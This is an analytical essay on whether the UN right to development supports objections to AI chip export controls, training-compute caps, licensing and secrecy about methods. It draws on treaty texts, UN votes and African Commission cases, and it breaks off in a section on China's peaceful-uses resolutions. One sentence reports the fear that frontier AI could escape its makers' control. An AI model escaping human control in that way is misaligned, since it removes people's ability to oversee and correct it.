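# The right to development as a claim against restrictions on AI capacity

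## What does the right to development say, and which AI restrictions is it raised against?

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) is the founding text of the right to development, a human right that entitles every person and every people to take part in development, contribute to it and enjoy its results. For decades diplomats invoked the right mainly in arguments about trade, aid and debt. Some governments and scholars now invoke it, or similar language, to oppose rules that keep countries from buying the chips that run advanced artificial intelligence, and proposals to limit the size of AI models. They object that such rules would preserve the present ranking of rich and poor countries. Defenders of the rules reply that some AI systems may be too dangerous for anyone to build freely.

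### Where the right came from

Most accounts of the right to development begin with a 1972 lecture in Strasbourg by Kéba M'Baye, a Senegalese jurist, on development as a human right. *A longer African history* (Plagis) notes that he is known as the father of the right, and *Declaration on the Right to Development* (Subedi, 2021), a note for the UN's legal library, also credits him with first proposing it. *The Right to Development* (Whelan, Kanade and Puvimanasinghe, 2020) starts earlier, with a speech that Senegal's foreign minister, Doudou Thiam, gave to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 1966. Thiam argued that independence had not closed the economic gap between developed and underdeveloped countries. According to *Under the Aegis of Man*, an article on the speech, he said the ratio of their incomes had risen from 15 to 1 in 1938 to 35 to 1 in 1966, and he expected it to reach 40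 to 1 by 2000. He blamed a division of labour in which former colonies sold raw materials and bought finished goods on worsening terms.

Who came first matters because the two men meant different things. Thiam meant a right held by poor countries, with corresponding duties on rich ones. At Algiers in 1967, he argued before the Group of 77 (the developing countries' bloc at the UN) that aid was no longer charity but a legal obligation. At Lima in 1971, a group of Latin American states argued more concretely that developing countries could demand that the international community remove "any impediments to development", and that outside pressure on a country's use of its own natural resources amounted to economic aggression. Whelan and colleagues stress that none of this was yet a claim about human rights. An official who calls a chip embargo an obstacle to his country's development is making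 the same argument those states made at Lima.

These demands contributed to the New International Economic Order, a programme the General Assembly adopted on 1 May 1974. It called for new terms in trade, industrialisation and the transfer of technology. That December the Assembly also adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. The words "human rights" do not appear in the declaration on the new order, and they appear once in the Charter because the United States insisted.

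M'Baye instead took the idea to the UN Commission on Human Rights, which he urged in 1974 to recognize development as a human right, though he too laid most of the responsibility on rich countries. France, West Germany and the Netherlands responded the following year that development policy must not infringe civil and political rights. The drafters therefore started with two concerns, the standing of poor states and the claims of individuals.

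In 1981 the Commission asked fifteen government experts to draft the text. They chose a declaration rather than a treaty but could agree on little else. The majority, from developing states, held that the right belonged to peoples and states. After four years the Commission sent the unfinished papers to the General Assembly, which amended the text and adopted it on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. Two of the American objections that Whelan and colleagues list bear on the dispute over AI. The United States objected that the experts had strayed into economics, trade and arms control, and that some of the most vocal supporters of the right denied their own citizens the chance to develop themselves.

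### The clauses that matter

The Declaration has a long preamble and ten short articles. *Frequently Asked Questions on the Right to Development* (2016), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), acknowledges that the Declaration is not itself binding. Parts of it, however, rest on treaties that are. The argument is still based on the Declaration's wording, and several clauses support different conclusions.

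Article 1(1) gives the right to individuals and peoples alike, who may "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development in its economic, social, cultural and political forms. Each verb sets a different requirement. A farmer enjoys development when an accurate rain forecast reaches her phone, whoever produced it. It is less clear that her country contributes to development if it never helps make such tools. The development must also be one in which all human rights can be fully realised, which excludes growth that a government achieves through repression.

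Article 1(2) ties the right to the self-determination of peoples, which includes full sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. This was the core of the Lima position, and it gives a people a strong claim over the lithium or copper in its ground. It gives them a much weaker claim to a processor designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan, because a chip is not a natural resource of the country that wants to import it. An argument for access to chips therefore has to rely on self-determination in general or on another article.

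Article 2(1) makes the human person the central subject of development, who should be its active participant and beneficiary. Article 2(3) gives states "the right and the duty" to formulate national development policies. This is the textual basis for what development economists call policy space, a government's freedom to choose its own development strategy, and the clause a government will invoke when another state's rules obstruct its AI plans. However, the policies must aim at the constant improvement of the well-being of the entire population, on the basis of people's "active, free and meaningful participation" and a fair distribution of the benefits. A ministry can therefore rely on the clause to build a national language model that helps schools, but not to use the same model to watch dissidents.

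The Declaration's passages on cooperation are the most useful ones for anyone who wants access to technology. Article 3(3) gives states a duty to cooperate in ensuring development and eliminating obstacles to it, and commits them to promoting a new international economic order. In article 4(2) the UN General Assembly called international cooperation essential in providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities" for their development. A chip can easily be read as a means, a data centre as a facility and an embargo as an obstacle. But the Declaration doesn't list the means or appoint anyone to decide which are appropriate. Subedi observes more generally that it prescribes no specific course of action and leaves the methods to the UN and its members. A rich state could plausibly claim to meet article 4(2) by funding clinics and selling AI services at a discount.

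The preamble closes by granting "equality of opportunity for development" to nations and to the people in them, in almost the same words the Commission on Human Rights had used in 1979. This is the part of the text that comes closest to supporting the complaint that a few countries are allowed to build something the rest are not. But preambles help readers interpret a text and don't normally create duties. A common rule could also, in principle, respect equality of opportunity even if countries that start from different places end up with different things.

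Article 7 tends to help the defenders of restrictions. Under it, states should promote international peace and security, do their utmost to achieve general and complete disarmament "under effective international control", and spend the savings on development. The Assembly therefore treated arms control as a way to support development. If frontier AI resembles a weapon, article 7 supports limits on it, and supports limits with international inspection more strongly than one country's export list. People dispute how close the resemblance is, because a model that might help an attacker also has civilian uses, such as tutoring children and checking X-rays.

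Article 9(2) is a saving clause that bars anyone from reading the Declaration as contrary to the purposes and principles of the UN, or as implying that any state, group or person has a right to acts "aimed at" violating the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two human rights Covenants of 1966. A laboratory that runs a reckless experiment doesn't aim at a disaster, so the wording on acts "aimed at" violating rights would mostly not cover it. The reference to the UN's purposes is a stronger constraint, because the first purpose in the UN Charter is to maintain international peace and security.

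OHCHR describes the right to development as equal to other human rights, neither a "super right" that contains all the others nor a "mini right". This matches the preamble to the Declaration on the Right to Development, which rules out promoting some human rights as a justification for denying others. So neither a government's appeal to development nor its opponents' appeal to safety is enough to settle a dispute over AI restrictions.

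### What a country can do with AI

The Assembly had no reason to mention AI in 1986, and UN bodies took up the connection only recently. Their first concern was that AI would be regulated too weakly. In 2023 the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, which advises the Human Rights Council, announced a study on "artificial intelligence, regulation and the right to development". It warned that without robust laws AI could take people's jobs, and with them their effective participation in development, and that high-risk uses could cause serious physical harm. South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, likewise treats AI as both a source of human progress and a danger to the right. By the time the UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled the study for discussion on 14 September 2026, "cultural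 rights" had replaced "regulation" in its title. People can therefore invoke the right for or against rules on AI, depending largely on what the rules are.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse without a separate design for each task. A model that leads in one year is ordinary a year or two later. Developers train a frontier model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs fit an enormous body of text and other data.

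Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that this process takes. For the usual kind of language model a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter for the model to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer.

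Regulators like to measure the number of operations used to train a model because developers can estimate it before they start, and because large training runs need many chips, which are hard to hide. But it is a rough guide to what a model can do, because training methods improve and the same number of operations produces more capability each year.

A country's AI capacity, meaning what it can do with AI, comes in four levels:

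- **Using foreign services.** Clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, have worked with an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model. This takes an internet connection and a budget. It also leaves the user exposed if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the service.
- **Adapting existing models.** AI Singapore, a national programme, built later versions of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages on open models from Meta and Google. An open model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that others can download and change it. Adapting one takes engineers, local data and a modest number of chips.
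- **Training one's own models.** Apertus is an example. Its makers chose the data and the design themselves and ran the training on a Swiss public supercomputer.
- **Training at the frontier.** OpenAI and Google do this in the United States, with data centres that cost billions of dollars.

Indigenous capability is a country's own ability to build and change AI systems with people, data and computers that it has or controls. It begins with adapting existing systems, and a country can have quite a lot of it without coming near the frontier. This is easy to miss when both sides of the dispute treat "access to AI" as one thing.

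### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction here means any rule that limits who may obtain AI chips, train models above a set size, or receive the knowledge needed to do so. Four kinds come up repeatedly.

Chip export controls forbid the sale of powerful AI processors to certain countries or require a government's permission for it. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on chip-making machines. One state or a few allies impose such controls on countries that never agreed to them. The United States cast the only vote against the Declaration, and Japan abstained. The controls restrict frontier training most, but they can also limit the training of smaller national models. They can limit adaptation too, because running an adapted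 model for millions of users requires good chips. Use of foreign services mostly continues unless the supplier's government separately cuts it off.

A cap on training compute would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a fixed number of operations. So far, such caps have only been proposed. A single state could cap its own developers, but supporters generally have in mind an agreement among many states, since a cap achieves little if rivals ignore it. The level of AI capacity affected depends on the number chosen. Apertus, a Swiss model, would be legal under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP but would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP about six times over. A country therefore needs to know the figure before it can judge whether a cap is fair to it. Unlike an export control, a cap would also bind the leaders in AI, though they would presumably keep whatever they had already trained.

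Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model. The regulator examines the developer's safety tests and security before deciding. One state can do this at home, and several could agree on common standards or set up a joint agency. If only very large models need a licence, the rule affects frontier training but not the other levels. The rules are formally the same for every applicant, but a country with few specialists may find the paperwork and testing a heavier burden than getting the chips. If the only competent regulator is in another country, permission to build depends on that country's goodwill.

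Secrecy about methods withholds knowledge rather than hardware. This knowledge includes the parameters of trained models, the recipes for training them and the designs of chips. Companies already keep much of it secret for commercial reasons. A state could require secrecy by classifying research or controlling the export of technical data, and a group of states could agree to do the same. This may affect smaller AI programmes than the other three restrictions do, even though it sounds the mildest. If developers stopped publishing the parameters of strong models, programmes like Singapore's would have to use older or weaker ones. A country that trains its own models would lose published methods that help it save money and avoid mistakes. People who only use foreign services would notice very little.

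Under the Declaration, it matters whether one state imposes a rule or many states agree on it. A common cap with inspections somewhat resembles the international control in article 7, and a country that helped negotiate the cap has at least cooperated in the sense of article 3(3). An export control is harder to describe as cooperation, because the countries it targets learn of it only when it is announced.

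People who want such limits fear that frontier AI could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its makers' control. They think this adds to global catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or disables a large share of humanity. States that control chips have a further motive, keeping a military and economic lead over their rivals.

The strength of the evidence for a catastrophic risk from AI is contested, but preventing a catastrophe is also a concern of the right to development itself. The Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development wrote in 2023 that future generations have as much right to development as present ones, and a catastrophe would take that right from them. The dispute is therefore about whether the right covers building AI or whether a people has what the Declaration promises once it can use AI built by others, and, if the right does cover building,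 whether the risk of a global catastrophe can override it.

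## Does the right bind states, and can a government claim it?

Before making any argument about AI, a government that invokes the right to development against a chip embargo must show that the embargoing state owes it a legal duty and not just a political promise. It must also explain why a government can claim a right that the Declaration gives to persons and peoples.

### What binds and what does not

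Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to its members but can't impose obligations on them, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. The states that voted for the Declaration in 1986 therefore made a political promise. If one of them breaks it, the others can complain, but no court will order that state to comply based on the Declaration alone.

Assembly resolutions can contribute to binding law through custom. A customary rule forms when states behave consistently because they think the law requires it. Votes are evidence of what states think the law requires, but consistent behaviour is harder to find. Rich states give aid and share some technology, and they almost never describe this as a legal obligation under the right to development. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is also not bound by it. The United States, whose companies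 design most of the leading AI chips, could cite a long record of objections.

That record has a gap in 1993, when 171 states, including the United States, agreed by consensus on a declaration at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. It reaffirmed the right to development as universal, inalienable and an integral part of fundamental human rights, and added that a lack of development does not justify cutting back internationally recognised rights. *Reinvigorating the right to development* (Deva, 2023), by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right, relies on the same text to limit the right, which must also meet the needs of future generations. The declaration makes it awkward for any of those states to deny that the right exists, but it doesn't settle who must do what for whom, and it isn't legally binding.

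The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights goes further than the Declaration because it is a treaty. It entered into force in October 1986, weeks before the Assembly adopted the Declaration. Article 22 gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development, and requires states, individually or collectively, to ensure that peoples can exercise it. Nearly every African state has ratified the Charter, but that duty binds only the states that ratified. Kenyans can bring complaints against their government under Article 22, for example, but Kenya can't use it against the United States. Deva also notes that some national constitutions include the right, such as article 30 of Malawi's, which binds only Malawi.

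The members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, included the right to development in their 2012 human rights declaration and addressed it again in another declaration in October 2025. These declarations show that support for the right extends beyond Africa and the older disputes over aid, but they are political texts and give no government a legal claim to processors.

Treaties that bind almost every state contain pieces of the right. Under articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, members pledge joint and separate action for economic and social progress. The two human rights Covenants of 1966 open with the right of all peoples to pursue their development freely. A June 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice is discouraging for anyone arguing that general duties like these forbid an embargo. Nicaragua had complained that the United States cut off aid, slashed Nicaragua's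 sugar quota and then stopped all trade. The Court held that this economic pressure did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state may stop trading when it likes unless a treaty commitment or other specific obligation prevents it. Nicaragua won on the embargo only because it violated a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A country challenging chip controls would be in a better position if it also had a specific treaty to rely on.

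### What the draft covenant would require

*Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023) presents a draft treaty on the right, written by five legal experts and endorsed by Akram as the Pakistani chair of the Human Rights Council's working group. Akram changed its title from "convention" to "covenant", although the experts disagreed about the change. He concedes that the two words have the same legal effect, but says he chose "covenant" to put the right on the same footing as those in the Covenants of 1966.

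Article 8(5) would be the most useful clause for a country under an embargo. Each party would promise not to nullify or impair another party's ability to set and carry out its own development priorities, including in matters of trade and investment. Suppose that Kenya and the United States had both joined, and that the United States refused a licence for processors that Kenya planned to use to run an adapted AI model in its public clinics. Kenya could argue that the refusal impaired a development priority. The United States could answer that the clinics can rent computing power from a data centre abroad, so the refusal blocks only Kenya's preferred way of meeting that priority. The promise would apply only between parties, so if the United States stayed out, which is likely, Kenya would have no argument under this clause.

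Article 10 contains the duty to respect the right, and its main clause has no territorial limit. A party must refrain from any law, policy or practice that nullifies or impairs the right, or that impairs another state's ability to meet its own obligations under it. A government could argue that it owes its people progress on health and education, that it needs chips to deliver some of that progress, and that an embargo, by making this harder, impairs its ability to meet its obligations. The argument's weakness is its broad reading of "impair". Tariffs, subsidies and immigration rules all make something harder for some other country, and if every such effect counted, most trade policy would be unlawful. An interpreter would have to set a threshold, because the draft doesn't contain one.

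Defenders of AI restrictions could rely on article 11, which would require a party to take necessary and reasonable measures to stop the companies it can regulate from impairing the right, inside or outside its territory. A state that hosts a frontier developer would therefore owe a duty to people abroad whom the developer's products might harm. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the host state could cite article 11 to justify restricting the model's release, and people in Lagos or Dhaka could cite it to demand the restriction. Under article 24, a party's decisions also must not compromise the ability of present and future generations to realise their right.

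The duty to cooperate in article 13 is mostly soft. Parties would have to remove obstacles to the right and take concrete steps to mobilise "technical, technological, financial, infrastructural" resources so that poorer parties can meet their obligations. That could describe a data-centre fund, but the passage on access to science, technology and innovation refers to "enhancing" cooperation and to sharing knowledge "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner who doesn't like the terms can decline. A poor country could fairly complain if rich parties did nothing, but it would find it much harder to show that they owed it any particular chip, model or sum of money.

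Article 14, on coercive measures, has the strongest language. It makes certain measures a violation of the right to development in themselves, and parties would have to refrain from them. A complainant would have to establish several things:

- The measure is economic, political or of some other type. An export control easily qualifies, whether one state imposes it or several do.
- Its aim is to coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. This fits a government that withholds chips until another country changes its foreign policy. It fits less well if the government simply wants the other country not to have the chips, because then it is not trying to extract anything.
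- It violates sovereign equality, freedom of consent or applicable international law. A complainant would therefore have to find much of the illegality outside article 14.

American controls on chip sales to China would raise a dispute about their purpose. They look like denial if officials present them as a way to keep military technology from a rival, but they begin to look like coercion if officials offer to relax them in return for concessions on other subjects.

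The covenant's enforcement provisions are deliberately weak. States would report voluntarily, and a body of independent experts would promote compliance in what article 28 calls a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". Persons and peoples could ask this body to comment when other states' failure to cooperate had harmed their right, but they could get nothing more than a comment. One state could take another to the International Court of Justice only if both agreed. Twenty ratifications would bring the covenant into force. Developing countries could reach that number without a single leading chip exporter, and the covenant would then bind mainly the countries that already accept its message.

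### The votes, and why states oppose a treaty

The Human Rights Council sent the draft to the General Assembly in October 2023. On 13 November 2024 the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, adopted its annual resolution on the right by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 127 to 23, with 32 abstentions. Each time, about 70 per cent of the states that voted or abstained were in favour. Only one state voted against the Declaration in 1986. The comparison is imperfect, because the recent resolutions refer to a possible treaty and the Declaration did not, but it suggests that many governments find the right easier to accept when it imposes no obligations on them.

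Global Policy UN Watch's *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (2024) reproduces the objections that states raised in 2024. The United States objected that the resolution seemed to protect states instead of individuals, and that "states do not have human rights". It added that none of the core UN human rights conventions recognises the right to development. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, said that many questions about the form and substance of a treaty remained open. New Zealand, speaking also for Switzerland, supported the goal of development for all but doubted that a treaty was the way to achieve it. Chile, which abstained, wanted total clarity about the content of the right before it became binding.

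Chile's complaint seems the most damaging, because it came from a Latin American government with no obvious interest in chip controls or in denying other countries aid. The words "impair" and "mutually agreed terms" in the draft are examples of the obscurity it objected to. But some of that obscurity is the fault of governments that stayed away from the drafting, so they are poorly placed to complain about it. Akram told the committee that a group of countries from the global North had dissociated themselves from the negotiations, and that the others finished the text over four rounds without them.

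Mihir Kanade, the Indian lawyer who chaired the drafting group, thought much of the opposition was political. He argued that a delegation that rejects collective rights is rejecting the first article of both 1966 Covenants, and that one that treats cooperation as optional is contradicting the UN Charter. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that peoples can't hold rights. The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including that first article. But Kanade's answer doesn't fully justify the draft covenant, because a state can accept that a people may pursue its development freely and still deny any duty to sell them anything.

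The American reasons from 2024 are a better guide to Washington's objections to this particular right than its vote in 2025, when voting against a Third Committee text had become close to routine for the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*, the American delegate described numerous proposals in 2025 as "a globalist wish list", and Denmark, for the European Union, regretted that almost all the texts states used to adopt by consensus had gone to a vote.

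Pakistan had wanted the Assembly to adopt the covenant during the session that began in September 2024, but it did not. By the Declaration's fortieth anniversary in 2026, states had a draft and a reliable majority but still no treaty. At an anniversary meeting on 23 September, China's representative, Sun Lei, called on states to advance the drafting of a convention, according to a report for China's state news agency, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026). The African Group asked for "meaningful operationalization" of the right. At another anniversary event on 30 October, the Ugandan chair of the Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau called on states to move from words to implementation, according to *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (China Daily, 2026).

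### Persons, peoples and states

The American remark that states have no human rights repeats an argument that Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, made at length in *In Search of the Unicorn* (1985), a year before the Assembly adopted the Declaration. Donnelly held that human rights are the rights a person has simply as a human being, so a state cannot have them. A people may have rights of some kind, but he did not think they could be human rights. He thought supporters had confused what is right with what someone has a right to. It would be good if Senegal grew richer, and rich countries may act badly if they do nothing about it, but it doesn't follow that Senegal has a right to be richer. He also worried that repressive governments would use a right to development as an excuse.

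Peter Uvin, a political scientist who also worked in development aid, criticized the Declaration more harshly than the idea behind it. In *From the right to development to the rights-based approach* (2007), he called it the kind of rhetorical victory diplomats like. Developing countries got a right with the name they wanted, while rich countries made sure it was not binding and did not oblige anyone to transfer resources. He also complained that the right was vague and duplicated rights already in the treaties, and that no one could identify which parties had clear duties.

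Arjun Sengupta, the Indian economist who served as the UN's Independent Expert on the right from 1998 to 2004, tried to answer both kinds of critic by defining the right more tightly. What people have, he argued, is a right to a process of development in which they come to enjoy all their rights together. He wrote it as a list of quantities, or vector:

R = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, g)

Each r is the degree to which people enjoy one right, such as food, schooling or free speech, and g is growth that is consistent with those rights. R improves if at least one item goes up and none goes down. Suppose a ministry buys AI processors and uses them to tutor children. The figure for education rises, and if nothing else falls, the right to development advances. If the ministry also uses the processors to track journalists, the figure for free expression falls and R does not improve. This partly answers Donnelly's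 worry about dictators, since growth can't make up for repression. But Sengupta's rule can't rank the many policies that help one right a great deal and hurt another slightly.

Sengupta proposed "development compacts" to settle who owes what. A developing country would adopt a plan to realise particular rights, and donors would commit to paying an agreed share of the cost if the country met its own commitments. The compacts would provide the identifiable parties and duties that Uvin was looking for. But donors would have to sign them, so their duties would bind them because of the compact as much as because of the right.

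Later defenders have concentrated on the collective side. Deva argues that some rights, such as freedom of association and the right to a healthy environment, have both individual and collective dimensions. Freedom of association is a weak example, because each person holds the right individually even though people exercise it together. The environment is a better one, since a city's residents can only have clean air together. A language is similar. If AI developers ignore Wolof, the loss falls on the community that speaks it and can't be remedied one speaker at a time. Global Policy UN Watch recorded that South Africa also described the right as both individual and collective in the committee's debate on 25 October 2024.

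Donnelly seems to be right about states but wrong, at least as a matter of law, about peoples. The Declaration, the African Charter and the first article of both Covenants all name peoples as holders of rights. None of them gives the right to development to a state, and neither does the draft covenant. Even its provisions most favorable to governments, articles 3(h) and 8(5), give states a right to regulate and to make development policy "on behalf of the rights holders".

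Diplomats often speak of the right to development as if it belonged to states rather than people. South Africa told the committee that "nations" have a right to follow their own path without outside interference, and in September 2026 Sun spoke of the equal right of all "countries" to pursue development. This is harmless in casual speech, but in a legal argument it leaves out the people who hold the right and the possibility that they disagree with their government.

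### The Endorois case

The best-known decision on the right came from such a disagreement. The Endorois are a community of roughly 60,000 herders who had lived for centuries around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley. In the 1970s the Kenyan government turned the area into a game reserve and moved them out. They lost grazing land, salt licks for their cattle and the sites of their religious ceremonies. The Endorois said officials had promised them land, money and a share of the tourist income, but had delivered very little of it.

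Two organisations took the case to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African Charter. Kenya replied that elected local councils had represented the community, and that a community in a democracy should contribute to the well-being of society at large, not only to its own. In effect, Kenya was claiming that the government had spoken for the Endorois and had weighed their interests against everyone else's.

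The Commission disagreed in a decision that became public in 2010. It found that Kenya had violated article 22 along with the community's rights to property, religion, culture and natural resources. It treated the right to development as having two parts, one about process and one about results, and in the passage that Deva quotes, it held that "fulfilling only one of the two prongs" is not enough. Kenya failed on both because it had not properly consulted the Endorois or obtained their consent, and they had not shared fairly in the benefits. The Commission added that food aid would not have been sufficient, because development should leave people with more choices and capabilities. It recommended that Kenya recognise the community's ownership, return the land and pay compensation and royalties. Kenya has been slow to do so, and the Commission has no means of forcing it to comply.

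The reasoning against Kenya would apply almost unchanged to a government that cleared herders from their land to build a data centre and defended this as national development. A dispute with a foreign chip exporter would not help that government's case. The herders would get less from the draft covenant than the Endorois got from the Charter. Under the covenant, persons and peoples could make a request to the expert body only about other states' failure to cooperate, so they could not use it to challenge an eviction by their own government.

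The Commission has also heard a government complain on behalf of its people. In 2003 it decided a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda, whose armies had occupied its eastern provinces. The Commission found that the three states had violated article 22, among other provisions, because they had deprived the Congolese of their resources and so of their development. Occupying territory and taking its resources is very different from refusing to export something. At about the same time, the Commission considered an association's complaint about the trade sanctions that Burundi's neighbours had imposed after a coup in 1996. The complaint relied partly on article 22, and the Commission found no violation. The neighbours had acted jointly and with the backing of the Organisation of African Unity, so the decision doesn't show how the Commission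 would have judged a purely unilateral embargo.

### A freedom, a claim not to be obstructed and a claim to be helped

Much of the confusion about a "right to AI" comes from using the word "right" for three different positions. A country has a *freedom to build* if it does nothing wrong by building. Others need not help it, and they may compete with it and hire away its engineers. It has a *claim not to be obstructed* if others also have a duty not to interfere. It has a *claim to be helped* if others must supply something it lacks, such as money, training or chips.

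The freedom has the best support. A sovereign state may generally do what international law doesn't forbid, and no treaty in force forbids training a large AI model. Article 2(3) of the Declaration confirms that states may make their own development policy. A government must still respect the rights of the people it governs, and a state can give up part of the freedom by signing a treaty that caps training compute. A state that declines to sign keeps its legal freedom, although it may face considerable pressure. Most countries already have this freedom, but it is worth little to them without hardware.

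The claim not to be obstructed has political support and some legal support. The Congo case shows how a people can win against foreign states that use force. In December 2025 the Assembly also voted by 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, for a resolution against unilateral economic measures. The United Nations describes it as urging states to eliminate measures that UN organs have not authorised or that are inconsistent with international law. But that resolution isn't binding either, and the Nicaragua judgment remains an obstacle to a claim based on general international law. Articles 8(5), 10 and 14 of the draft covenant would make the claim much stronger in disputes between parties to the covenant.

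One key question is whether refusing to sell counts as obstruction. A government that stops its own companies from exporting chips seems closer to withholding help than to obstructing development, because the importing country is no worse off than if those companies had never existed. American controls go further. They cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and Washington has pressed allies to restrict their own firms. When a third government prevents a willing seller in one country from trading with a willing buyer in another, that can fairly be called obstruction. An objection under the right to development is therefore stronger against the parts of a control that restrict trade between other countries than against a plain refusal to export.

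The claim to be helped is the weakest in law, at least for anything specific. The Charter's pledges and the Declaration's passages on cooperation support a general duty to assist, and a rich state that did nothing would have trouble defending itself morally. But neither text requires any particular country to give a particular technology to another, and the draft covenant wouldn't either, because it relies on mutually agreed terms. Uvin's description of a right without obligations to transfer resources still fits this claim.

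Governments will make most of these claims, because they negotiate, buy in bulk and appear before international bodies. That is reasonable, since a people has no diplomats of its own and most embargoes would go unchallenged if only private citizens could object to them. But a government that relies on the right acts as its people's agent, so others can ask whether it is serving them. The draft covenant would require popular participation in making development laws and policies, and the Declaration requires a fair distribution of the benefits. A government would have a strong case to speak for its people if it debated its AI plan in parliament, published the budget and used the computers in schools and hospitals. It would have almost no case if it wanted the same computers for its security service and jailed people who objected.

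A government that invokes its people's human right to development abroad can't easily treat questions about their other human rights as interference. In a 2024 debate recorded by Global Policy UN Watch, for example, Egypt's delegate called the right to development both individual and collective, but warned in the same speech that human rights should not become a condition for development finance. The warning is understandable, because rich countries have often used such conditions selectively. An exporting state is also a poor judge of whether a rival's government represents its citizens, because it gains from deciding that the government doesn't.

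People keep their right to development even under a bad government. If an embargo keeps a diagnostic tool out of hospitals, the patients lose it whether or not they chose their rulers, and the exporting state owes them a justification even if it owes their ministers none. A state that allowed chip sales to hospitals and universities but refused them to the police would take the people's claim more seriously than one that banned all sales, provided that someone could check where the chips end up.

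## Who has invoked it against controls on technology and AI?

Most official complaints that technology controls violate a right have come from China. Its diplomats made the argument at the UN through four resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, and its spokespeople made it when the United States tightened rules on AI chips. Governments in Africa and Latin America have complained too, though usually about who writes the rules for AI rather than about the chip controls.

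### The peaceful-uses resolutions

The first of China's four texts was UN General Assembly resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). It builds on the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which combine their bans with promises about civilian science. The Assembly recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It also noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist. The resolution doesn't define "undue" or give an example, and it mentions neither AI nor the right to development.

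The resolution is narrower than this language suggests. The Assembly urged states to promote cooperation without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations, and in particular not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A state that never undertook to export processors could comply without changing its restrictions on them.

The Assembly also invited governments to submit their views, and China connected the subject to AI in its reply. *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called peaceful use an inalienable right that international law confers on every country. China accused "certain countries" of restricting or blocking normal technology transfer in fields including artificial intelligence and semiconductors. It also complained about company blacklists,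 visa refusals for researchers, and political pressure on third countries to stop their firms from selling high-tech products to China. The last complaint is the strongest because it goes beyond a refusal to sell.

In the same document, China accepted that states have a sovereign right to control exports and said the existing groups of exporting countries play an important role in preventing the spread of weapons. But it objected that some governments had expanded their controls far beyond that purpose.

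The Assembly adopted a second text, resolution 77/96, in December 2022, and a third, resolution 79/80, two years later. The third has the same title as the first, but its wording is harsher in most places. In it the Assembly described the restrictions as "undue and increasing" and included among them "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". It also dropped the words "in accordance with relevant international obligations" from the clause recognising the right to exchange technology. But where the 2021 text said export control groups should ensure that no restrictions block what developing countries need for sustainable development, the 2024 text rules out only "undue" ones.

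Unlike the 2021 text, resolution 79/80 mentions the right to development. The Assembly recognised the opportunities that science and technology offer for "the full enjoyment of the right to development by all". This presents technology as a means of enjoying the right, which doesn't imply that every restriction on technology violates it. The resolution also doesn't cite the 1986 Declaration.

China has gained support with each vote. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), 78 states voted in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when 53 voted against and 24 abstained. Brazil and Colombia moved from abstaining to voting yes, Argentina moved from abstaining to voting no, and India and Mexico abstained. SIPRI attributes much of the support to older grievances about Western sanctions, national export controls, and what developing countries see as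 rich states' failure to keep the weapons treaties' promises of civilian technology. These grievances are a reason not to dismiss the majority as a bloc that China controls.

### Why many states vote against them

Australia gave its reasons at length in a reply included in the UN Secretary-General's 2022 report on the first resolution. Australia has chaired the Australia Group since 1985. This is one of four informal groups of exporting countries that agree on lists of sensitive goods. The others are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Their lists are not legally binding, and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

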